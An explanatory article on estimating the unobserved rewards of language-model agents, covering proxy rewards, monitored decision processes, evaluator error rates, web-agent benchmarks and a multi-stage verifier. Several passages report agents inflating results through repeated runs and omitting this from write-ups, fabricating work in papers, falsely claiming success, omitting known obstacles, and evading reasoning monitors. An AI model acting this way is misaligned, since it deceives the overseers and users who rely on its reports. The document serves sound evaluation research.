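# Approximating the Unobserved Reward of Language-Model Agents: Heuristics and Evaluator Models

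## What an agent's reward is and why it often cannot be observed

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task over several steps. At each step, the model reads some text, calls a tool (such as a search engine, a code editor or a company's order database), reads the result and picks the next step. It continues until it gives a final answer. The agent's trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the instructions, every action and tool result, and the final answer. Companies use these agents, individually or in teams, to browse the web, serve customers, write software and do research.

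An agent's reward is a number that measures how well it did. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. In chess, the rules determine the reward, since every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. When an agent works for a real person, the work either was or was not what the person wanted, so in that sense a true reward exists, but usually no part of the system reports it. Developers therefore substitute a proxy reward, a score they can compute.

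We will use one example throughout. A customer bought two lamps at 40 dollars each, and one arrived broken. She asks the shop to refund the broken lamp and to show her the amount before anyone sends it. Three agents handle the request. An intake agent, which never sees the payment ledger, talks with her and writes a summary. A policy agent looks up the order and works out what the shop owes. A payments agent issues the refund without seeing the conversation.

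Researchers often describe such a team as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which several agents act on a shared state that none of them fully observes. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) gives a version for language models. The state $s_t$ at turn $t$ has two parts. Software can read the system part, $s_t^{sys}$, which includes the order record and the ledger. The user part, $s_t^{usr}$, is hidden and includes what the user meant and what she would accept. Each agent $i$ receives an observation $o_{i,t}$ that covers only part of the state, and produces an action $a_{i,t}$, which may be a tool call or a message to another agent. The agents' joint action $a_t$ then moves the state to $s_{t+1}$.

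Write $g$ for what the user wanted. The true reward of agent $i$ at turn $t$ is then

$$r_{i,t} = R_i(s_t, a_t, g),$$

and its reward for the whole attempt is the sum over turns. Strictly speaking $g$ belongs to the user's part of the state, but writing it separately shows where the trouble lies: to compute $r_{i,t}$, someone has to know both the state and the wish.

Chen and colleagues use a simpler reward, $R(s_t^{sys}, a_t)$, which is the same for every agent and leaves out the user's part of the state. This makes the reward computable, but it misses differences between users. If two customers leave identical ledgers behind, one content and the other still waiting for a replacement lamp she had asked for, both attempts earn the same score. The paper's experiments use Minecraft games, web search and tool use. During training, a labelling rule reads the environment's internal state and records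 facts that the agents could not observe, but a shop has no such access to its customers.

### Progress, correctness and instructions

The single number $r_i$ combines at least three things that people care about. Task progress is how far the work has moved toward completion. Correctness is whether the results are right. Instruction adherence is whether the agent followed the user's and operator's instructions, including those about how to do the task. These often go together, but one can't be safely inferred from another, because the lamp refund can go wrong in each of them separately.

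Suppose the agents show the customer an amount, she approves it without looking closely, and the money reaches her card the same day, but the amount is 80 dollars because the policy agent counted both lamps. Progress and adherence are fine, but correctness is not. Suppose instead that the agents find the order, work out 40 dollars and show her the figure, but then the payment tool times out. Correctness and adherence are fine so far, but she has no money. In a third case, 40 dollars arrives promptly, but the payments agent sent it without showing her the amount, which she had specifically asked to see. A check of the ledger would not reveal this failure.

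The score also depends on how the parts are combined. An equal-weight average gives each of these attempts two thirds, which looks decent even though all three outcomes were unsatisfactory. The alternative is to require an attempt to pass on every part. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark that asks agents to write follow-up papers to existing scientific work, along directions that the original scientists proposed. A submission counts as valid only if it passes on integrity (no fabrication or unverifiable claims), completeness (the required deliverables are there) and sufficiency (the work meets the scientist's standard). These tests correspond only roughly to adherence, progress and correctness, though the task description did spell out the required conduct in advance. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none passed all three tests. Twenty-one passed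 on integrity but failed on completeness, sufficiency or both.

When people judge an agent's work, they can also find that it succeeds in one part and fails in another. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in agent-written papers, describes an evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished conference submissions. The agents handled the engineering competently, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers.

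### Why nobody sees the reward

The most concrete obstacle is that the result lies inside a system where some tests are unsafe to run. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* that the environment in deployment is the production system, so a developer must not run a test that issues a refund or places an order merely to grade the agent. This doesn't rule out every check, since many only read data. A script can read the ledger without moving any money, but it also needs something to compare the ledger with. In a customer-service simulator, the benchmark's designers have written down the correct final state of the database for every task, and the reward is a comparison with that state. A live request has no such answer key, so reading the ledger would reveal that 80 dollars was paid out, but not that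 the amount should have been 40.

There is often no answer key for an agent's work, partly because the standard for success is in someone's head. The customer knows whether a repaired lamp would have done just as well, but she may not have thought to mention it. Writing such standards down takes work even with willing experts. Lee and colleagues asked ten scientists to state the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet, had a language model draft the specifications and grading criteria for 15 problems, and returned the drafts for correction. The scientists made 112 edits, and no shop will put that much work into a lamp. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how this affects the field. Most benchmarks of AI research ability use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, and those are the tasks on which agents have been found to make progress.

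An outcome may also arrive late or never. A card refund may take days to show up, and a customer who is refunded too much may never write back, so the lack of a complaint doesn't establish that the agent succeeded. In coding, too, only a small share of production sessions has a known outcome. Even in training environments, Chen and colleagues note, rewards tend to arrive late and cluster at the end of an attempt, which makes it hard to tell which earlier messages or actions contributed to them.

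Finally, the agents in a team share one output. If the payments agent sent 80 dollars because the intake agent wrote "lamps" in its summary when the customer had said "lamp", the payments agent did its own job perfectly but still took part in a failure. The shop could know the final result exactly without knowing $r_i$ for any single agent. Companies now describe systems with far more than three agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites a reported 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Methods for dividing a shared result among the agents are a separate subject.

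### The agent's own report

An agent's own account of its work is not a reliable substitute for observing the reward. The agent has the tool results and usually ends with a summary, but that summary is another output of the same model, which can write a good summary of bad work. Quinn and colleagues describe the typical case, in which the agent checks who the customer is, explains what it is about to do and ends with a confident confirmation, although the booking failed with an error.

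Recent findings suggest that the problem persists in better models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) summarizes a study by the research group Epoch AI in which two agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Neither came close to the recent human-made method used for comparison. Both then repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and their transcripts show that both had recognized this would inflate the results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and for only some of the metrics, and Sol's omitted them. The study covers a single task, and Owen and Bye say they cannot tell intentional cheating from confusion or incoherence, though the difference would have mattered little to anyone who relied on the write-ups.

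These write-ups are hard for an evaluator to judge because they were mostly accurate but left things out. A reader could find every sentence supported by the logs and still come away with the wrong idea. OpenAI reported a similar pattern in its own models the following month. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", and its overview, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the two new models as about level with their predecessor on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". In the lamp example, the equivalent would be telling the customer that her refund is on its way without mentioning the payment tool's timeout.

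Agents also fabricate work and results. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 114 of the 135 papers failed the integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The checker was a language model, GPT-6-Astra, and the agent that passed most often, on 11 of 15 papers, was also GPT-6-Astra. Since language models tend to favour their own output, the ranking of the agents may be biased. The overall count is harder to attribute to this bias, because the checker also failed four papers by its own model.

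These failures came to light because somebody compared the agent's report with the rest of the record. That is a reason to score the whole trajectory, including tool results, and to treat the final message as one claim to check. But scoring the whole trajectory doesn't guarantee an accurate score. The same OpenAI overview reports that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

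### Rewards seen through a monitor

Standard theory mostly assumes that an agent can observe its reward. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees the state and receives a reward after every action. The partially observable version hides some of the state, but the agent still receives the reward. For example, a poker player cannot see the other players' hands but knows how much he has won at the end of each round. The refund agents see neither the full state nor the reward.

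The monitored Markov decision process fills this gap. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) credits the framework to Parisi and colleagues (2024). The framework divides the world into an environment, where the task takes place, and a monitor, which governs what the agent learns about its reward. Each has its own state, and the agent takes an action in each. The environment produces a true reward $r^E$, but the agent sees only the monitor's output $\hat{r}^E$, which is either a number or the symbol $\bot$, meaning "unobservable". The monitor also produces its own reward, $r^M$, which the agent sees and which is typically a penalty for being monitored.

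*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) illustrates the idea with a human supervisor who gives the rewards. If the supervisor leaves the room, the rewards stop appearing, but the task is the same because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. So $\bot$ means that the reward is unobserved, not that it is zero. A learner that treated it as zero would conclude that careful work is worthless whenever nobody is watching. The agent's goal is still to collect as much true reward as it can, whether or not it sees that reward, minus whatever it gives up for monitoring.

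In the shop, the monitor might be an employee who opens a case on request and checks it against the conversation. Requesting a check is the monitor action, the time she spends is the penalty for it, and the system records $\bot$ for every case she leaves closed. The framework makes deciding how often to check part of the problem, and it shows that familiar methods can fail here. Many learning algorithms explore by optimism, which means they start with a high estimate for anything untried, try it, and then correct the estimate. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that must choose between a small coin nearby and a large one further off, in a world where each step carries a small penalty and the agent sees what a coin is worth only after pushing a button. The optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for both coins, so it takes the small one because that ends the walk sooner.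 Since it never pushed the button, it never sees the coin's value and cannot correct its estimate.

Sometimes an agent cannot work out the best way to act, whatever strategy it uses. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* calls a problem solvable if at least one way of acting is best under every reward function that fits the agent's observations, and unsolvable otherwise. In an example from the 2025 exploration paper, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can never observe which, so it cannot learn through practice whether to go left. Similarly, if a shop never finds out whether customers would have preferred a replacement to a refund, its agents cannot learn this by processing more refunds.

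In practice, developers replace the model's $\bot$ with an estimate. This helps only to the extent that the estimate adds outside information, such as a rule somebody wrote or a language model's general knowledge of what customers want. The estimate can also be wrong, whereas the monitor in the examples above shows either the true reward or nothing.

### Evaluators and their errors

An evaluator is whatever produces the proxy reward, whether a person or an automated system. A heuristic is a set of fixed rules or code, such as a script that returns 1 if exactly 40 dollars went to the customer's card and 0 otherwise. A judge is a general language model prompted to score a trajectory; it might read the whole lamp case and return 0.8. A critic is a model trained specifically to predict a score, for example on 5,000 past cases with known outcomes. It might estimate a 0.7 chance of success once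 the policy agent has found the order. A rubric is a written list of criteria, so a trajectory that meets four out of five scores 0.8. A person or an automated system has to apply the rubric, and combinations are common. In *Into the Unknown*, a judge answers each question on the scientists' rubrics four times, and the benchmark uses the average.

To measure how good an evaluator is, researchers need attempts whose true outcomes they know by some other means. For example, a careful employee might check 100 refund cases by hand and find that 60 succeeded and 40 failed. The evaluator might pass 54 of the successes and 10 of the failures.

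| Term | Meaning | In the 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | A failed attempt that the evaluator counts as a success; the rate is the share of all failed attempts | 10 of 40, or 25% |
| False fail | A successful attempt that the evaluator counts as a failure; the rate is the share of all successful attempts | 6 of 60, or 10% |
| Precision | Of the attempts the evaluator passes, the share that truly succeeded | 54 of 64, or 84% |
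| Recall | Of the attempts that truly succeeded, the share the evaluator passes | 54 of 60, or 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond what chance would produce | 0.66 |

Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. The evaluator and the employee agree on 84 of 100 cases (54 passes and 30 fails). The evaluator passes 64% of cases and the employee 60%, so random verdicts in those proportions would agree 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.40 = 52.8% of the time. Kappa is the agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible agreement above it: (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.66. This correction helps identify a useless evaluator that passes everything. Such an evaluator would agree with the employee on 60 of 100 cases and have perfect recall, but its kappa would be 0 and its false-pass rate 100%.

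Quinn and colleagues argue that the false-pass rate is the most important one to track, because a false pass lets a broken agent into service and inflates the reported success rate, while a false fail only causes a retry. That seems right for a benchmark, but in a live system the harm from a false fail depends on what the retry does. If the evaluator wrongly marks the lamp refund as failed and the payments agent tries again, the customer gets her 40 dollars twice.

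### What a proxy is for

How much each kind of error matters also depends on how the developer uses the score. One use is to report a success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's coding agents succeeded 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. An evaluator can misjudge many individual cases and still estimate the rate well if its errors roughly cancel. The one in the table would report 64% success when the true rate is 60%. But inferring a trend from the March and October figures requires assuming that the evaluator's errors stayed about the same.

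Another use is to choose among attempts. A shop could have its agents draft four replies and send the one with the highest score. The ranking matters much more than the absolute scores here, since an evaluator that scores all four replies too high still picks the best one if it ranks them correctly.

A score used for training must meet a higher standard, because training changes the model in whatever direction raises the score. Chen and colleagues contrast two common sources of reward for training: automatic checks, such as rules and unit tests (small programs that test a piece of code), and reward models that developers train on people's preferences between outputs. When a program can verify success, automatic checks generally need fewer resources and are more objective.

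The shop can also use the score to alert a person. If it sends an employee every case that the evaluator marks as failed, she receives 36 of the 100 cases in the table. Of these, 30 need fixing and 6 were fine. She doesn't see another 10 bad refunds because the evaluator passed them.

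## Web agents scored by fixed rules and by language models

A web agent clicks, types and opens pages in a browser to change something on a site or find an answer. These agents are useful for testing evaluators because researchers have scored the same attempts with fixed rules, with language-model judges and by hand. AgentRewardBench, which Xing Han Lù and colleagues released in April 2025, was the first benchmark for judges of web agents. It contains 1,302 trajectories, which four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL) produced on tasks from five older benchmarks. WebArena and VisualWebArena use self-hosted copies of shopping sites, forums and similar sites. WorkArena and WorkArena++ use ServiceNow, which companies use to keep internal records and requests. In AssistantBench, the agent answers questions using the open web.

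An expert reviewed every trajectory and recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects (changes that nobody asked for) and whether it repeated itself. Annotators agreed 89.3% of the time. Lù and colleagues then compared the labels with the verdicts of twelve language-model judges and the results of the older benchmarks' own rules.

### One task, scored by a rule and by a judge

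The rules mostly follow the pattern set out in *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023). If a task requires an answer, a program checks whether the agent's answer is identical to a prewritten correct one or contains it. For answers that can be phrased in many ways, the program uses a language model to judge whether the two mean the same, so even a "rule" may depend on a model's judgment. If the task changes something on a site, a program fetches the relevant content from the page or the database and looks for required keywords. One WebArena task is to ask a forum whether the user needs a car in New York. The program opens the newest post and requires "/f/nyc" in its address and "a car in NYC" in its text, so an agent that posted "Do I need a car in New York City?" would fail.

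*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) extended these rules to tasks that depend on images and added a classifieds site with 65,955 listings. One task asks for the cheapest red Toyota between $3,000 and $6,000. Suppose the user also wants the agent to leave a comment offering $5,000 under the listing. The task writer would look up the right car in advance and write a rule that opens its page, fetches the latest comment and checks that it contains "$5000" or "$5,000".

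The rule fails an agent that finds the right car and writes "Would you take 5k?", even though that is what the user wanted. It passes an agent that writes "$5,000 is far too much for this car". It also passes an agent that makes the offer on the right car and on four others, because it checks only one page. The rule's author can prevent each of these errors, but only by anticipating it. Some goals also have too many valid outcomes to list, such as buying a green hoodie for under $10. For that request, Koh and colleagues have an image model answer questions about the product the agent chose.

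A basic judge needs no task-specific preparation. In a single call, a language model receives the user's goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final page, and returns a verdict. The page is either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a text outline made for assistive software such as screen readers. The judge will interpret "5k" correctly, but it may lack evidence. The final page shows one Toyota with a new comment under it. Only the search results, several steps earlier, showed whether the site had a cheaper red Toyota, so the judge has little evidence on that point besides the agent's own remark that this one is the cheapest. If the judge receives the page as text, it may also be unable to tell that the car is red.

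An agent's remarks are weak evidence of how well it performed. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning distorted judges' verdicts, even though the actions and pages stayed the same.

### Missed successes and false passes

On AgentRewardBench, the rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so they missed almost half of the successful attempts. The best judge, GPT-4o reading the accessibility tree, had a higher recall of about 83% but a lower precision of about 70%, so nearly a third of the attempts it passed had failed.

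These two numbers determine how far a reported success rate is off. It follows from their definitions that

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

The ratio is 0.67 for the rules and about 1.19 for the judge. The table applies these figures to 1,000 hypothetical attempts, of which 300 succeeded.

| | Rules | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts passed | 200 | 356 |
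| True successes among them | 168 | 249 |
| False passes | 32 | 107 |
| Successes missed | 132 | 51 |
| Reported success rate (true rate 30%) | 20% | 36% |

The judge's reported rate is closer to the truth, partly because its 107 false passes offset its 51 missed successes. Lù and colleagues nevertheless treated precision as the more important measure because they had in mind developers who use a judge to select successful attempts for training. In that setting, a false pass trains the agent on bad work, while a missed success only makes the training set smaller. The judges of early 2025 were less precise than the rules they might have replaced. But someone has to write a rule for every task, whereas a judge can score requests that nobody anticipated.

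Preferring precision also assumes that the successes a rule misses are much like those it accepts. If a rule rejects every offer phrased as "5k", a training set filtered by that rule contains only offers with the full figure written out. That hardly matters for car offers, but in other tasks this kind of filtering could remove every example of a particular way of solving the task.

### Errors that differ between agents

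If an evaluator lowered every agent's score by a third, the ranking would survive. The rules did not do this. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, list the success rates from AgentRewardBench by agent. On the WebArena tasks they were:

| Agent's model | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
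| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

Claude leads Qwen by almost 22 percentage points according to the experts. Under the rules, the lead is only 1.3 points, mainly because they miss so many of Claude's successes. Under the judge, it is roughly half the experts' figure, mainly because the judge passes so many of Qwen's failures. Qwen also scores higher than GPT-4o under both methods, although the experts' scores place Qwen nine points lower. A developer choosing between Qwen and GPT-4o would have picked the wrong model with either method, and the agreement between the two methods would have seemed to confirm the choice.

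Wang and colleagues returned to these trajectories in November 2026 with newer judges. On 300 tasks that both Claude and Qwen had attempted, Claude led by 10.67 points according to the experts and 0.67 points according to the rules. The lead measured by the judges depended on what they were asked. Claude led by 8.33 points when a judge called Astra was asked to predict whether each attempt had really succeeded, and by 1.33 points when it was asked whether the record supported success, given the same attempts and evidence.

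Astra's verdicts became stricter for both agents, but much more so for Claude, whose success rate fell from 26.67% to 14.50% while Qwen's fell from 18.33% to 13.17%. When the question included a third option, Astra labeled 23.2% of Claude's attempts and 12.7% of Qwen's as unresolved, which helps explain Claude's larger drop. More of Claude's records left room for doubt, and a judge limited to yes or no must still assign doubtful cases to one or the other. The shift was smaller with the two other judges, Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, and in some settings it could have been zero.

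A developer who wants to estimate how often an agent succeeds should ask the judge whether success is more likely than failure, while one who is about to act on a single result may want proof of success. The resulting scores measure different things, and readers can't tell which one a published success rate reports unless it comes with the judge's instructions.

### Side effects and repetition

The judges did much worse on side effects than on success. Their precision was very low, so most of the attempts they flagged had no side effect according to the experts. High precision is hard for any evaluator to achieve when the event is rare. For example, if 50 of 1,000 attempts have a side effect, and a judge catches 40 of them but wrongly flags one in ten of the other 950, it raises 95 false alarms and 40 correct ones, for a precision of about 30%.

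A typical end-state rule would miss the four unwanted offers on other cars, because it checks only what its author listed. If a company uses a judge as a safeguard and most of the attempts it flags are harmless, an employee who has to read them all will soon stop reading them carefully.

Some repetition, by contrast, may be detectable without a judge. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, describe an agent that clicked a button labelled "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". They suggest a simple program that looks for repeated actions with no change on the screen. In their taxonomy, 29.5% of genuine failures come from this kind of loop, so the program could identify the cause of many failures with almost no computation. They have not tested it, and they warn that it might also flag an agent that is sensibly waiting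 for a page to load.

### Changing what the judge reads

Wang and colleagues also changed the evidence while keeping the question fixed. In one VisualWebArena task, the user wants the product in the second row and second column of a page. Qwen clicked the second product in the first row, and Claude clicked the correct one. Given the original records, Astra predicted that both attempts had succeeded, but when asked for proof, it endorsed neither. Earlier screenshots did not show which attempt was correct because the requested position was off the screen. After the researchers added saved layout data that linked each position to its product and page, Astra distinguished the two attempts under both questions.

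Extra evidence can also remove a difference between an evaluator's verdicts on two agents. Another task asked for a "Development Laptop (PC)", and the order confirmation named a Dell XPS 13. When the record identified the order button but not the product, Astra predicted that Claude had succeeded and that Qwen had bought the wrong thing. Astra passed both once the record included the product page, which showed that the two names referred to the same laptop.

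These two cases were chosen to show a mechanism, so they are weak evidence of how often it occurs. Dong and colleagues ran a broader test on 150 trajectories that benchmarks had scored as failures. They had GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model look for wrong verdicts, with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of GPT-5.5's verdicts and 13 of Claude's. GPT-5.5 then found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. A judge that reads only text can therefore repeat the errors of the rule it is meant to check.

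### Auditing the failures

In a study published in July 2026, Dong and colleagues examined how many recorded failures were real. They used 150 trajectories, 93 from AgentRewardBench and 57 from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Two models reviewed the trajectories, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every one on which the models disagreed. The study found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases the evaluator had rejected valid work, and in 4.7% the task was broken. Another 3.3% remained unclear.

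| Benchmark | Failures audited | Valid work rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A broken task differs from a false fail because the agent really did not succeed. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, agents ran into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep programs out, and a search engine that had stopped working. A better evaluator would not have changed these results. The benchmark's designers have to repair or remove these tasks.

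Dong and colleagues' 10.7% is a share of all failure verdicts, most of which are correct because the agents usually fail. It is therefore compatible with AgentRewardBench, where the rules missed 44% of successes. In the imaginary 1,000 attempts above, the rules fail 800, and the 132 missed successes are 16.5% of those. For individual benchmarks, the experts' labels and the rules' precision listed by Xue and colleagues imply that about 24% of the failure verdicts on WebArena and 15% of those on VisualWebArena should be wrong. Dong and colleagues found that evaluators had rejected valid work in 22% and 13%, respectively. With 23 cases from each benchmark, such a close match is partly luck, but two separate groups of reviewers reached similar results.

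The overall figure is less precise than it looks. On the 104 cases that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer, and Cohen's kappa between the two human groups was 0.59. The audit covered only failures, so it did not measure false passes.

In October 2026, Gan, He and colleagues found in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* that the problem persists with a recent agent. They ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four set-ups and reviewed the failures by hand. The rules had marked between 9 and 14 successes per set-up as failures, lowering the measured success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. The usual causes were correct answers in the wrong format, changes to a site that the final check overlooked, and agents that reached a valid result but ended the attempt in a way the scoring program did not accept.

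Errors of this size can change the conclusion of an experiment. When Gan and colleagues raised the agent's limit from 15 to 25 steps, its score fell from 49 tasks to 43, which suggested that the extra steps did harm. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57, so evaluator errors accounted for nearly all of the apparent drop.

### When a rule is reliable

The difference between WebArena and WorkArena suggests that rules are more accurate when a task's result is structured data. A WorkArena task ends with a record in a company's database, and the rule compares its fields with the required values. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among WorkArena's 24 failures, though with so few cases the error rate could plausibly be as high as about one in eight. On AgentRewardBench, every WorkArena attempt that the rules passed was a true success. On AssistantBench, where the program measures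 how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, only a quarter of the attempts it passed were true successes.

A closed system alone doesn't make rules reliable. WorkArena++ uses the same kind of company software for tasks that combine several pieces of work. The experts gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o a success rate of 18.4% each on these tasks, while the rules passed only 8.1% and 4.6%, respectively. The gap is probably due to the length of the tasks, which gives agents more points at which valid work can differ from what the task's author expected. A rule is therefore most reliable when the system is closed and the task has a single valid end state that the author can describe completely.

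Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) designed the tasks in *ComponentBench* to have these properties. On one test page, the agent sees three similar tables and must filter the one for invoices to show late payments in euros, then press that table's own "Apply" button. The program checks that both filters are correct and applied, and that the other two tables are unchanged. It therefore catches some side effects, which most of the rules above would miss. Every task also lists wrong end states that must not pass, and a person completed each task twice to make sure it worked. However, the tasks take people only 2.7 steps on average, so they are much smaller than the work people would normally give an agent.

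Better programming can help with larger tasks too. *WebArena Verified* describes a review of all 812 WebArena tasks. The review clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced text matching with comparisons suited to each type of answer, so that a date or a price can count as correct in more than one format. For tasks that change something, the program checks the site's underlying data. A comparison by type would accept the offer of "5k" if somebody had thought to treat it as a price. These methods would not help with a request that has many good outcomes, or with a live site whose data the developer cannot read.

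### Evaluators after early 2025

The judges in AgentRewardBench were early-2025 models that each made a single call, and later evaluators did better. Xue and colleagues developed WebJudge, in which a model first lists the task's requirements, then rates every screenshot for relevance and keeps the important ones, and finally gives a verdict based on these and the agent's actions. In the Toyota example, it could keep the search results that show the other cars. WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because Xue and colleagues had found that agents' false claims of success often misled another judge.

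With the same version of GPT-4o, WebJudge reached a precision of 73.7% on AgentRewardBench, compared with 69.8% for the basic judge. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, its precision rose to 82.0%, close to that of the rules. But like the rules, WebJudge with o4-mini had low recall. It put Claude's success rate on WebArena at 33.3%, while the experts put it at 55.1%.

Another approach is to collect better evidence. When an agent sets a filter on a shopping site, the browser sends the site a request that usually contains the chosen values. The evaluator in *WebRetriever* (2026) combines rules with these requests, so it can check, for example, whether the agent really sorted a list of cars by price. Such checks matter because Xue and colleagues had traced 57.7% of the errors of OpenAI's Operator agent to filters and sorting. On attempts by three agents at tasks on live websites, the evaluator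 agreed with people 97.0% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best version of WebJudge.

Some of this gain may come from the underlying model, since the new evaluator used Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is stronger than the models behind WebJudge. The percentages also measure raw agreement, without kappa's correction for chance. People judged about 30% of the three agents' attempts successful, so an evaluator that marked every attempt as a failure would agree with them about 70% of the time, more often than one older judge in the same comparison, which agreed 66.9% of the time. Against this baseline, the rise from 87% to 97% is large, and it removes about three quarters of the remaining disagreements.

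A stronger model alone seems to help less. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), which also re-examined some of AgentRewardBench's labels, put GPT-5.2 into two older judges. False passes became much rarer, but false fails became more common.

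## A multi-stage verifier for computer-using agents

In April 2026, Corby Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, published *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. The paper compares those two older judges with a new one, the Universal Verifier, which divides the judgment of one attempt into about ten steps. Most of these steps are separate calls to a language model (GPT-5.2 in the main version). The verifier returns a process score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent worked, a yes-or-no verdict on the outcome, and a list of what went wrong at which step of the attempt.

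In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The agent's attempt produced 14 screenshots.

### Writing the rubric

The verifier first writes a rubric from the request, without access to the attempt. For the face wash, it wrote three criteria: identify the product that one of the magazines recommends, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the last step before payment. The rubric stops there because it treats payment as needing the user's explicit permission, although "buy it" arguably already gives that permission.

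In early versions, one call both wrote the rubric and scored the attempt. The model tended to write criteria that were lenient or matched what the agent happened to do. Writing the rubric first, in a separate call, removes this bias.

Language models also add requirements to rubrics that the user didn't ask for. One user wanted a live music event in Nashville from Eventbrite and songs by its performers from Spotify. An older rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, so the agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Under the improved rubric, the same attempt earned 5 of 6 points and passed.

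When one criterion depends on another, an agent can lose points twice for a single mistake. In one task, an agent was asked for the net worth of the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, which is one letter longer, and then looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducts points for the wrong name but not for the search that followed, because it judges each criterion by whether the agent acted reasonably on what it knew at that point. The attempt still fails on outcome because the user gets the wrong answer.

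Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. A user asked what a window seat costs on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on certain dates, and asked to be told if there were no flights. The price criterion, worth 4 points, counts only if a flight exists. There was a flight, and the agent earned 1 of those 4 points and 10 of 13 overall. Without a flight, the verifier would have dropped the criterion, and the agent would have scored 9 of 9.

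Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics. The estimate is informal, but errors in the rubric could plausibly do serious harm, since every later step uses it.

### Collecting the evidence

Next, a model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion. In the face wash attempt, screenshot 9 scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the other two criteria, while screenshot 13, the last one, scored 10 for the purchase. The verifier keeps the few highest-rated screenshots for each criterion. A judge given all the screenshots has to find a few important details among dozens of images, and a judge given only the last few may never see those details.

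A model then writes down what each selected screenshot shows about its criterion. The verifier uses these notes to decide which conditional criteria apply and to fix false assumptions in the rubric, for example that a product is still on sale.

The verifier scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's written actions alone and once with the screenshots, because a model that sees the screenshots may use them to support claims the agent made without any basis. A difference between the two scores points to a possible fabrication or misreading. When the agent's account conflicts with a screenshot, the verifier trusts the screenshot. The face wash agent lost a point for writing "Caron" when the brand was "Cardon". Another agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. A human reviewer could easily miss that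 error.

Judging missing evidence takes more interpretation. If an agent looks through a business's whole site, finds no booking page and reports that there is no online booking, the verifier accepts the inference. But if an agent must name the top team in the NHL's Western Conference and checks only one of the conference's two divisions, the verifier counts the answer as a failure.

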